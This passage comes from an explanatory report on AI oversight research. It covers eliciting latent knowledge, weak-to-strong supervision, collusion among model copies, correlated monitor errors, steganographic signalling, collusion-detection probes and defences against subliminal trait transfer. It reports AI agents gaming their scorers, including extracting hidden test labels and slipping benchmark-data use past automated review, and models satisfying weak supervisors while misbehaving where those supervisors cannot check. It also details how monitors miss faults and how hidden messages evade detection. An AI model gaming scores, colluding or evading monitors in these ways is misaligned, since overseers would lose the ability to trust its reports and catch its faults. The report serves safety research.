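If the training data contains only the situations in the top two rows, both reporters score perfectly. If it includes a hidden theft that people mislabelled as safe, the human simulator scores higher, just as the student that learned the rule did. Removing every mistake from the labels would therefore leave the two reporters with equal scores.

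The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would favour the translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals from early 2022 and gives counterexamples to the main families. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second model. A reporter could then pass useful information through its choice of phrasing, which is another form of steganography.

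These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would. ARC suspects in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that better training data alone cannot solve the problem, and that training probably has to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this suspicion in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can measure temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine, so their feedback on a question about sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. They showed that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a method may instead produce a model that predicts how the developers would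 judge its answers.

The theorem implies that a perfect record in training cannot by itself guarantee honesty on questions the developers couldn't check. It doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internals.

### Evidence from models that satisfy weak supervisors

If a strong model learns what satisfies its supervisor, it should behave well where the supervisor can judge its behavior and worse where the supervisor cannot. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), Yang and colleagues reported that strong models appeared to meet their weak supervisors' expectations while misbehaving in areas the supervisors could not evaluate. The pattern appeared across the experiments and became stronger as the gap in capability grew.

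That result is consistent with the student predicting its supervisor's beliefs, but a simpler explanation is possible. Labels carry little information about areas the supervisor doesn't understand, so the student's behaviour there may depend mostly on its other training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to see which answer the student gives when the supervisor is confidently wrong and the student demonstrably knows better.

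The word-limit experiment by Yan and Hewitt comes close to such a case. The models learned to follow the faulty reward even though the prompt stated the word limit.

Anthropic's research agents also exploited flaws in how their overseers scored them. On maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents extracted hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, but they detected and disqualified such entries.

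The agents were already trained, so this is evidence about what a capable model finds when it pursues a score, not about what training on weak labels teaches. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Opus 4.8, reports methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. It also describes how a step such as secretly using benchmark data can still get past the automated review that approves a method before it runs.

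### The case that students learn the intended task

The main reply to these worries is that a pretrained model may already have a good grasp of whether code works or a statement is true, so a modest number of imperfect labels may be enough to point it to the right concept. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a reporter would generalise honestly, because translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer.

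Several of Burns and colleagues' results support this. Larger students copied fewer errors, and training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from a student's activations. That training raised the accuracy of a simple classifier, which used correct labels to read the activations, from 72% to 78%. Full training on correct labels reached 82%. The student had moved closer to the intended concept internally, though the researchers needed correct labels to recover it.

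*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to draw on such knowledge without correct labels for the hardest cases. During training, the quality of oversight varies, and the model receives an indication of how good it is. In use, developers ask the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator, hoping it can extrapolate from mediocre and good oversight to oversight better than any it has seen. But no ideal evaluator is available to check the result, and if the method depends only on behaviour, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues rules out a guarantee.

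Success on easy cases doesn't always carry over to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across all levels of difficulty. A developer who trains a model only on questions that people can answer is relying on it to generalise to harder questions, as models often did in the language tasks.

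The language tasks may also have been unusually favourable, because the students had probably seen people answer similar questions correctly in their pretraining text. A system with knowledge that no human has would have seen no such examples. Burns and colleagues addressed this by using image models pretrained without labels. A student supervised by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scored 64.2%, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and a ceiling of 74.9%. That is a PGR of 0.42, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the experiment did not test knowledge that no human has.

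Human supervisors may also be easier to imitate than small models. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they get practice at predicting what people will say, including what people get wrong. If imitation became as easy as it was in the experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the question, weak-to-strong training might do as badly as it did there. Burns and colleagues propose a more realistic check, in which children of about eight would supervise the strongest available models.

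## Copies of a model, coordination and shared blind spots

Adding a second overseer helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. The second overseer is often another language model, and sometimes a copy of the first. If both approve the same bad work, they may have exchanged a hidden message, made the same choice without communicating, or missed the same fault. Each problem needs a different remedy, but all three can produce the same transcript.

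### One approval with three possible causes

Suppose a coding agent submits a change that leaves out a check on who may read customer records. Its note explaining the change reads normally. Two reviewers, both copies of the agent's own model, approve the change in almost the same words. Three explanations fit:

- The agent's note contains a hidden message that tells the reviewers to approve.
- Both reviewers notice the missing check but approve anyway, because fewer checks make work easier for agents like them. They reason alike, so they reach the same decision without a message.
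- Neither reviewer notices that the check is missing.

A developer could try to tell these apart by replaying the review with fresh copies and one thing changed.

| What the developer changes | Hidden message | Matching choice | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the note and renames the variables | Reviewers object | Reviewers approve | Reviewers approve |
| Puts the same fault in code where approval gains the reviewers nothing | Reviewers object | Reviewers object | Reviewers approve |

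Neither replay is conclusive. A coded signal that survives rewording would look like a matching choice, and so would leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate actions as safer and more correct when they believe they took those actions themselves. Reviewers with this bias might excuse a fault in a copy's code that they would catch in code from another source, without any plan to help the copy. Keeping the code the same and changing only its stated author would test for this bias.

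Collusion means two or more models acting together against the overseer's interest without its knowledge. A hidden message that secures approval clearly qualifies and a shared blind spot doesn't, but a matching choice is harder to classify. It would count as coordination in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's strict definition of collusion requires that agents communicate, act harmfully, and would have acted differently without the communication. Checking the last condition requires replays, which are often impossible, so the paper's experiments count any communication followed by harmful action as collusion.

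In one of those experiments, two Qwen3 agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a bug limited how much text they could send, so neither could check the other's work properly. The researchers counted at least one agent's behaviour as collusive in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 found reasoning about collusion in the written record of only two of those rounds. Rose and colleagues say further analysis is needed to determine whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement.

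Copies can also make the same choice because one option stands out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. For example, two people who have lost each other in a station might both go to the big clock. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how focal points emerge among language models that cannot communicate. *More than Independent* (2026) applies the idea to groups of 2 to 128 copies that could break an explicit rule by passing answers through a shared wiki. While the wiki was empty, a copy with an answer and a copy looking for one could meet only if both picked the same page title. Once other copies had left notes, later copies could follow that precedent. In a group of 64 copies of Gemma 3 27B, copies that had read a page and later received an answer posted the answer more often when the page had contained more notes.

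Earlier work cited in *More than Independent* found that copies of a model match each other's answers much more reliably than people do, but less so when the target is harder, such as one exact scheme for hiding messages. Copies may therefore coordinate quite easily on an obvious choice, but independently inventing the same secret code is much harder. This distinction is less clear when copies can follow precedent, because Rose and colleagues count watching what other agents did as a form of communication.

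*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden coordination can also arise from misspecified rewards alone, without anyone requesting it.

### How often two monitors miss the same fault

Shared blind spots need no coordination at all, and they can remove most of the benefit of a second monitor. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share p of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is

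p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the share of faults that both monitors would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the extra share that both miss because of correlation. If each monitor misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor then catches only 45% of the faults that the first one misses, instead of 90%.

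Unrelated monitors can also show such a correlation. Suppose 2 in 11 faults are subtle. Each monitor misses none of the other faults but 55% of the subtle ones, independently of the other monitor. Each then misses 10% of all faults, and 5.5% get past both, as before. Adding a third monitor of the same kind would reduce the share that gets past all of them to about 3%. If the misses were independent across all faults, only 0.1% would get past all three.

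### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors, though it covers mostly older models, such as Llama 3.1 from 2024. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
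|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm with other features held constant. Accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

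These figures show which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A monitor that approves or blocks has only one way to miss a fault, so the important measure for two such monitors is the joint-miss rate, which is how often both are wrong on the same case. The figures don't give that rate directly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that also captures this:

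similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. The full version calculates agreement from the probabilities that models give to each answer. If we use only right-or-wrong verdicts, the two monitors in the earlier example agree on 91% of faults when their misses correlate at 0.5, compared with 82% for independent monitors. Their similarity is therefore (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, the same as the correlation.

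Goel and colleagues had nine open models, mostly from 2024, judge the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own. The correlation between score and similarity, after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

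A judge that gets a question wrong will credit any model that gives the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges consequently overrated models less accurate than themselves. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A weak overseer can therefore approve mistakes it shares and penalise a stronger model for being right.

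Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The study doesn't establish why, and its models are now old. But if the trend has continued, using monitors from several leading companies provides less protection than it seems to.

More recent studies express the problem as a number of effective votes. If n judges have errors with average correlation ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

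n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. However many judges there are, this can't exceed 1/ρ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even a thousand judges with that correlation would be worth less than 2.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, from seven model families. When they judged how pairs of sentences relate, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member alone scored 71.8%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth 3.51 independent votes.

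Choosing monitors from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. If two monitors each missed 10% of faults, with those correlations, 5.8% of faults would escape both monitors when they came from the same family and 4.1% when they came from different ones, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors could not be explained simply by model family, prompt style or training seed.

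Errors don't overlap this much in every task. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that most models rarely raised the same false alarm when they searched computer logs for attacks, and 350 distinct false alarms each came from only one or two models. The researchers note that missed attacks are harder to compare, though. A panel of models could disagree about which harmless events look suspicious and still miss the same attack.

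Monitors sometimes fail together because they read the same evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested twelve small open models from four families as payment approvers, with three sources of information. Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraud affected only those that read the corrupted source, whatever their family. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon showed the same pattern. Among the small models, however, failures that blocked correct payments also affected monitors that read other sources.

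Zanolini then compared two ways of combining the small monitors' verdicts. A rule that required approvals from at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on counting votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. But in one attack, only monitors from a single source approved a correct payment, so the two-source rule has no worst-case guarantee.

### Should a monitor be related to the model it watches?

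A monitor related to the model it watches may understand that model's habits better, but it is also more likely to share its blind spots. The best evidence for using a related monitor is the experiment in which ordinary GPT-4.1 extracted more information than GPT-5 from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1's enciphered plans, though GPT-5's refusals may explain part of the difference. The experiments with number lists offer less support than they seem to, because a shared base model has helped student models acquire a trait by training on the lists but has not helped them detect it by reading the lists.

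*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that judges related to the writer, Qwen2.5-7B, had no advantage in extracting information from its plain-language accounts. On one identification task, a judge with the same weights as the writer improved on its own baseline by 51.5% on a normalised scale, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved by 73.3%. DeepSeek is much newer, so its greater ability could have hidden a small benefit of being related. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the writer, scored 0.840 on the task, and DeepSeek scored 0.857.

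One argument against using a related model as a monitor is that it may be too lenient. Models acting as judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models were most lenient towards actions they had just generated. A similar problem arises when the overseer supplies training labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that strong students gained more from weak supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

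Two monitors from different model families don't necessarily work better together than two from the same family. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 open models from nine families on finding backdoors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had written into programs. Their scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.803, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Pairing a monitor with an equally capable partner from another family, instead of one from its own, lowered the pair's score by 0.008, which was within the noise.

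Monitors' skill affected their agreement much more than their model family did. Competent monitors agreed because they found the same backdoors, while weak ones disagreed because they made different errors, so low agreement can mean that a panel is bad at finding backdoors. Jha split agreement into a part due to some backdoors being easier for all monitors to find and a part due to shared error. The two parts were related in opposite directions to how much a pair improved on its better member, so overall agreement predicted almost none of that improvement. No method of choosing panels by low correlation beat the single best monitor on new data.

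With 22 monitors, models from the same family agreed significantly more than models from different families, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two more monitors. Few of the 24 were highly skilled, so the study is weak evidence about pairs of frontier models.

For faults visible in plain text, the evidence favours prioritising a monitor's skill over its model family. If the developer suspects that the model is using a private code, it may be worth adding a monitor from the same family, but that monitor's approval shouldn't count as independent evidence.

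### What agents' messages can reveal

Replays and better monitors depend on someone suspecting that a message matters. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what a monitor can learn by passively watching messages between agents. One agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read an incident report and told another where to send it. The report also contained a private yes-or-no fact that the task didn't require.

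In one experiment, a program generated up to 16 ordinary messages and chose which one to send according to a private fact. A simple public rule then recovered the fact from each of the 8,192 test messages. Routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for honest messages. The program had to control how the model's messages were sampled, so the experiment is better evidence about compromised software than about what a model could do by itself.

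| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic checks of structure, characters or how predictable the text is | 0.49–0.50 |
| Monitor that knows the selection rule, one message | 0.645 |
| Monitor that knows the selection rule, 16 messages | 0.972 |

Pooling messages helped, just as more tosses make a biased coin easier to detect. But the informed monitor had something to detect only because honest messages already revealed a little about the private fact. Pandey and colleagues proved that, in a balanced case, the change in the distribution of messages is proportional to how strongly honest messages already depend on that fact. If honest messages reveal nothing about it, a monitor cannot detect the choice among them from the messages alone.

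A second version of the program barely changed the distribution of messages for each destination. The public rule still recovered the fact 97.7% of the time, and every monitor without access to the private facts performed near chance. These results are consistent with Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's theorem on the limits of auditing transcripts.

A monitor that sees each message together with the private fact behind it has better evidence than one that sees only the message. In the simplest example from Pandey and colleagues, the total variation distance between honest and leaking pairs is 0.5, so by the formula for the ceiling, the best monitor can judge a single pair correctly 75% of the time. With the message alone, it could be right only 50% of the time.

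### What several agents' activations can reveal

Agents' activations might reveal collusion even when their text does not. Rose and colleagues simulated committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to steer the vote secretly and a private channel for planning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to give each agent a suspicion score. They then combined information across agents, for instance by taking the highest score, comparing the top two scores with the other two, or measuring how similar the agents' activations were.

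These detectors were trained on committee discussions and tested on other tasks, including a game of blackjack in which a card counter signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

| Test | Agents | Result of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden signals in blackjack | Four open models | AUROC of 0.99–1.00 |
| Sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and other new tasks | Llama-3.1-70B | Caught 38% at a false-alarm rate of 1% |
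| Agents approving work they could not check, without instructions to collude | Qwen3 | AUROC of 0.73 |

Given a few examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs by reading the blackjack transcripts. The detectors were nearly perfect, but they were tested on only 20 colluding and 20 honest runs per model, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the test without instructions to collude, three of the five methods did no better than chance.

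A more basic weakness of the instructed tests is that every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The agents were copies of Qwen3-14B in committees of three to eight.

A probe the researchers trained by the method of Rose and colleagues did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' context. The probe had relied mostly on that text, although removing it also gave the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may account for some of the drop.

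The decision itself was partly detectable. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to join the scheme, and trained another probe on those choices. Without the instruction, this probe still had an AUROC of 0.73. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A classifier that knew every agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret goal in public before the vote.

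Probes could also respond to a goal that no prompt mentioned. The researchers fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies and others on honest agents' replies. The probe that had mostly responded to the prompt separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it raised false alarms in 21% of runs with the agents fine-tuned on honest replies. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

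Neither approach has been shown to reliably detect collusion that agents were not instructed or trained to attempt. On published conversations of this kind, the prompt-reading probe performed at chance, while a simple word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues ran a version of the same set-up and found almost no open discussion of collusion, so reading the text can work well on one set of runs and poorly on another.

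Mohsin and Rahman also ran a code-review task, similar to the earlier example, in which each proposed change contained a flaw such as a missing access check. Honest reviewers sometimes approved the flawed code too, so flagging every group that voted to approve would have raised many false alarms. A rule based only on votes caught 15% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The prompt-reading probe caught 87%, but its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.75 without the instruction to collude. The reviewers in the earlier example never received such an instruction, so the probe would have lacked the cue it relied on most.

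## Oversight that does not depend on recognising the signal

A probe trained to detect an instruction to collude is little help when models collude without one. An overseer can avoid this problem by checking what a signal does, or by disrupting it, without knowing what it looks like. One check on effects is the steganographic gap, which measures how much a text helps its reader. Similar methods exist for leaks between customers, for training data and for finished models.

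### Running the request again

If an assistant gives one customer another customer's address and the address looks plausible, an overseer cannot detect the leak from that conversation alone. The overseer can check by replaying the request after changing only the other customer's data. If the address in the reply also changes, it came from that data, barring chance variation.

Xu tested whether monitors need the second run or can imagine it. Nine models judged leaks that no single conversation could reveal. Xu varied the information the models received and whether they were given a rule telling them to compare the values. In another version, Xu showed six of the models the customer's true value.

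| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined runs were useless because the monitors had nothing to base them on. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four possible values. Usually the monitors repeated the value they had already seen. A real second run was also of limited use to monitors without the rule. Even with both the second run and the rule, individual models' results ranged from 70% to 100%.

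A replay can miss a leak by coincidence. In a separate test, each run drew the other customer's value at random from four possibilities, so two runs gave the same value a quarter of the time. With k runs, a leak stays hidden only if all k values match, which limits a monitor that compares values to

balanced accuracy = 1 − 4^(1−k)/2

This is 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. Monitors that compared only the requested value scored 88.4% and 99.3%, so a few repeats removed almost all the loss.

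More repeats don't help if the leak is somewhere the monitor doesn't check. Xu added a passing mention of a second detail to the replies, and that detail could also leak.

| What the monitor compared | Caught leaks in the requested value | Caught leaks in the other detail | Flagged clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

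The narrow comparison missed 98.6% of leaks in the other detail. The broad comparison caught most of them, but it also reacted to harmless differences, because a language model rarely words a reply the same way twice.

Xu also calculated how severe this trade-off must be. Suppose a reply contains m details, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s of the details and blocks on any difference has a balanced accuracy of

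1/2 + (s/m)(1 − q)ˢ/2

With ten details and q at 20%, the monitor does best by comparing four or five, but reaches only 58%. With q at 1%, it can compare all ten and reach 95%. Reducing harmless variation therefore helps much more than choosing the details well. For example, the monitor can compare the addresses themselves instead of the sentences that contain them.

A replay procedure that works for one problem may fail for another. Xu adapted it to sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, by reversing the user's stated opinion in the second run. The average score was 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 50%, and GPT-4o scored lower with the comparison rule (89%) than without it (99%). Both models date from 2024. In sessions with tool use, two of seven models lost up to 39 points as the sessions got longer, while the others held steady or improved.

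Replay also requires an overseer who can rerun the system with altered data, which an outside customer usually can't do. It only tests for dependence on the data the overseer thought to alter. And a system that can tell a replay from a real request could behave well on the replay.

### Finding what several weight updates share

Rerunning a request doesn't help a developer who has bought a set of number lists. The lists contain evidence that the developer can't read, but a student with the right base model can pick it up, so the developer can train one on the lists and examine how its weights change. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in STIFLE, a method released in October that doesn't require the developer to know or guess the trait.

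The method assumes that a teacher leaves its trait in everything it writes, while the skills that a student learns vary from task to task. It has five steps:

1. Collect m datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each dataset, and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The result is an update Δⱼ for each dataset.
3. Average the updates to get Δ̄.
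4. Calculate the scatter matrix S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ, which records how much the updates differ along each direction.
5. Calculate S⁻¹Δ̄ and scale it to length 1. This is the estimated direction of the trait.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ roughly divides the average in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose each of four updates has only two components, one for the trait and one for a skill.

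| | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Update 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Update 3 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Update 4 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 9 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 0.56 |

The average update points mostly towards the skill, which is five times as large as the trait, but after the division it points almost entirely towards the trait. Real updates have far more dimensions than there are datasets, so S has no ordinary inverse, and the researchers invert it only within the small relevant space.

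Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by the square of its mean. In the example, this is 0.01 for the trait and 0.36 for the skill. They proved that the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skill's, plus a small error. In the example, that is less than 0.1%.

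The guarantee needs three assumptions. The trait must appear in every update with the same sign, and much more consistently than any skill. Its strength must not rise or fall with the use of any skill. And the datasets must vary enough for their task-specific effects to cancel out in the average.

To test the method, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a favourite animal and had it write datasets for ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names or minerals, computer code and news summaries. They fine-tuned a LoRA addition on each, estimated the trait's direction from nine of them, and tried to remove it from the tenth. The edited model had weights

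base + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

where û is the estimated direction, ⟨Δ, û⟩ is the update's component along it, and α sets how much of that component to subtract. For owls and butterflies, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference without reducing performance on the task.

At larger values of α, between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned its animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer with no idea what to look for could therefore identify the trait from the answers. Above that range, the model wrote gibberish. Choosing the right amount to remove, however, does require a test for the trait, so the developer has to identify it first.

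STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. With nine updates in a space of millions of dimensions, there is almost always some direction along which all nine have the same component. The researchers therefore call it a screening procedure. To interpret its result, someone must change the model along that direction and see what happens.

They also discuss two ways their assumptions could fail. If a skill depended on the trait, the method would confuse the two, though they consider this unlikely for preferences or misalignment. If the trait passed on unevenly, the method would miss it, but they argue that such a trait is less dangerous because students wouldn't reliably inherit it.

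That second argument is weak for backdoors. A trait that appears only on medical questions could be strong in one dataset and absent from the other nine, and still do serious harm to patients. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work. Their experiments also favoured the method by using the same instruction to create the trait in every dataset. They tested only one model, from 2024.

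### Why studies of paraphrasing disagree

If a signal lies in arbitrary choices of wording, rewording the data should destroy it. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether this works, mainly because they reworded different things.

Gisler and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi's team found less transfer after rewording the prompts. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompts in a maths reasoning dataset, but students still acquired the trait in many of their tests. Rewording a prompt changes the context in which the student learns, which may weaken the effect because it can depend heavily on context. But the teacher's replies are unchanged, so the signal is still in the data.

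In the experiment by Gisler's group, the teacher with the favourite animal wrote the paraphrases. Its choices of wording were the signal, so the paraphrasing put the trait into the data. That result is weak evidence of what would happen if a neutral model did the paraphrasing.

Draganov and colleagues found that a trait can survive even when a different model rewords every example. But their data was ordinary text, not numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work traced the transfer to subtle hints of the preference, which people and models can often find by reading. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it keeps these hints too.

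Rewording by an unrelated model should therefore work best against signals that are only in the form of the text, and poorly against signals in its meaning. A good test would be to have a neutral model reword the paraphrases by Gisler's teacher model, because strict checks had already removed most differences in meaning. Number lists can't be reworded without changing the numbers.

Paraphrasing the teacher's text also offers no protection if the student never sees that text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes several attempts at a task, a judge model with a hidden trait scores them, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. Traits still passed from judge to student. This requires that the trait affect the scores, that the scores favour attempts that move the student towards the trait, and that these effects accumulate until the trait shows in the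 student's answers. A developer who replaced or reworded all the data from outside models would still be exposed to this kind of transfer if one of those models did the grading.

### Changing the student or how it trains

A developer can also keep the key from the student by starting from a different base model. The transfer experiments described earlier suggest that this works fairly well for number lists but poorly for text that carries hints in its meaning. Developers can't always use a different base model, because they often train a new model on data from an earlier one in the same family.

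Yanagisawa and colleagues kept the base model and changed the training. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions:

loss = error on the training data + λ × KL(base ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. This is meant to hold the student back early on, then let it learn the task. The method does not need a key because it aims to make any signal harder for the student to absorb.

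The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives the averages.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the animal's probability, number lists | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in the animal's probability, maths reasoning | 3.32 points | 0.85 points |
| Gain in maths accuracy | 23.0 points | 22.2 points |

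Some failures don't show in the averages. In Gemma-3-4B, maths reasoning still raised the animal's probability by 4.1 points, down from 13.3. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its gain in maths accuracy. Freezing some of the model's layers was a worse compromise, and stopping training early didn't prevent transfer.

The timing of the penalty mattered in another test, in which the teacher reasoned about maths problems in French and the researchers checked whether a student would answer English questions in French. With ordinary training, the student did so in an average of 74.6% of replies over the course of training. Liminal training kept the rate at 5.5%, the same as before training. When the penalty applied only in the last pass, the rate was 39.1% and maths accuracy was lower.

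Feng and colleagues found almost the opposite about restricting a student. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student that could change all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while one limited to a rank-1 LoRA addition, the most restricted kind, named them 87% of the time. Students with high-rank additions hardly acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but penalising the size of their weight changes also strengthened transfer.

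More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different lists, students of every rank acquired the preference, and so did students with all their weights trained. This contradicts the conclusion of Nief's group that the transfer is an artifact of LoRA. Their finding that transfer rises and then falls with rank also disappeared when Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank. Feng and colleagues suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change to the student. A student with little freedom, or with too many examples to memorise, is more likely to find simple changes.

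The two studies used different penalties, which may explain part of the conflict. Liminal training penalises changes in the student's predictions on the training text. The teacher's numbers differ from the base model's mostly because of the trait, so the penalty opposes the difference that carries the signal. Feng's group mostly penalised changes in the weights. But when they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions increased transfer.

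The studies also chose their learning rates differently. Feng and colleagues reported the rate that gave the most transfer, while Yanagisawa's group used a single rate throughout. Liminal training might look less effective after a similar search over learning rates. Until someone runs that search, the result is promising but limited to particular settings, and developers shouldn't assume that regularisation in general offers protection.

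Tests of these defences can also miss preferences that have transferred to the student. Given Zhao and Zhong's results, a defence that reduces a student's preference for emerald may still leave it with a preference for green. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the target animal in everyday replies.

Inoculation prompting, the technique described earlier, also reduced subliminal transfer in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), but the developer has to name the trait in advance.

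### Keeping only what several sources agree on

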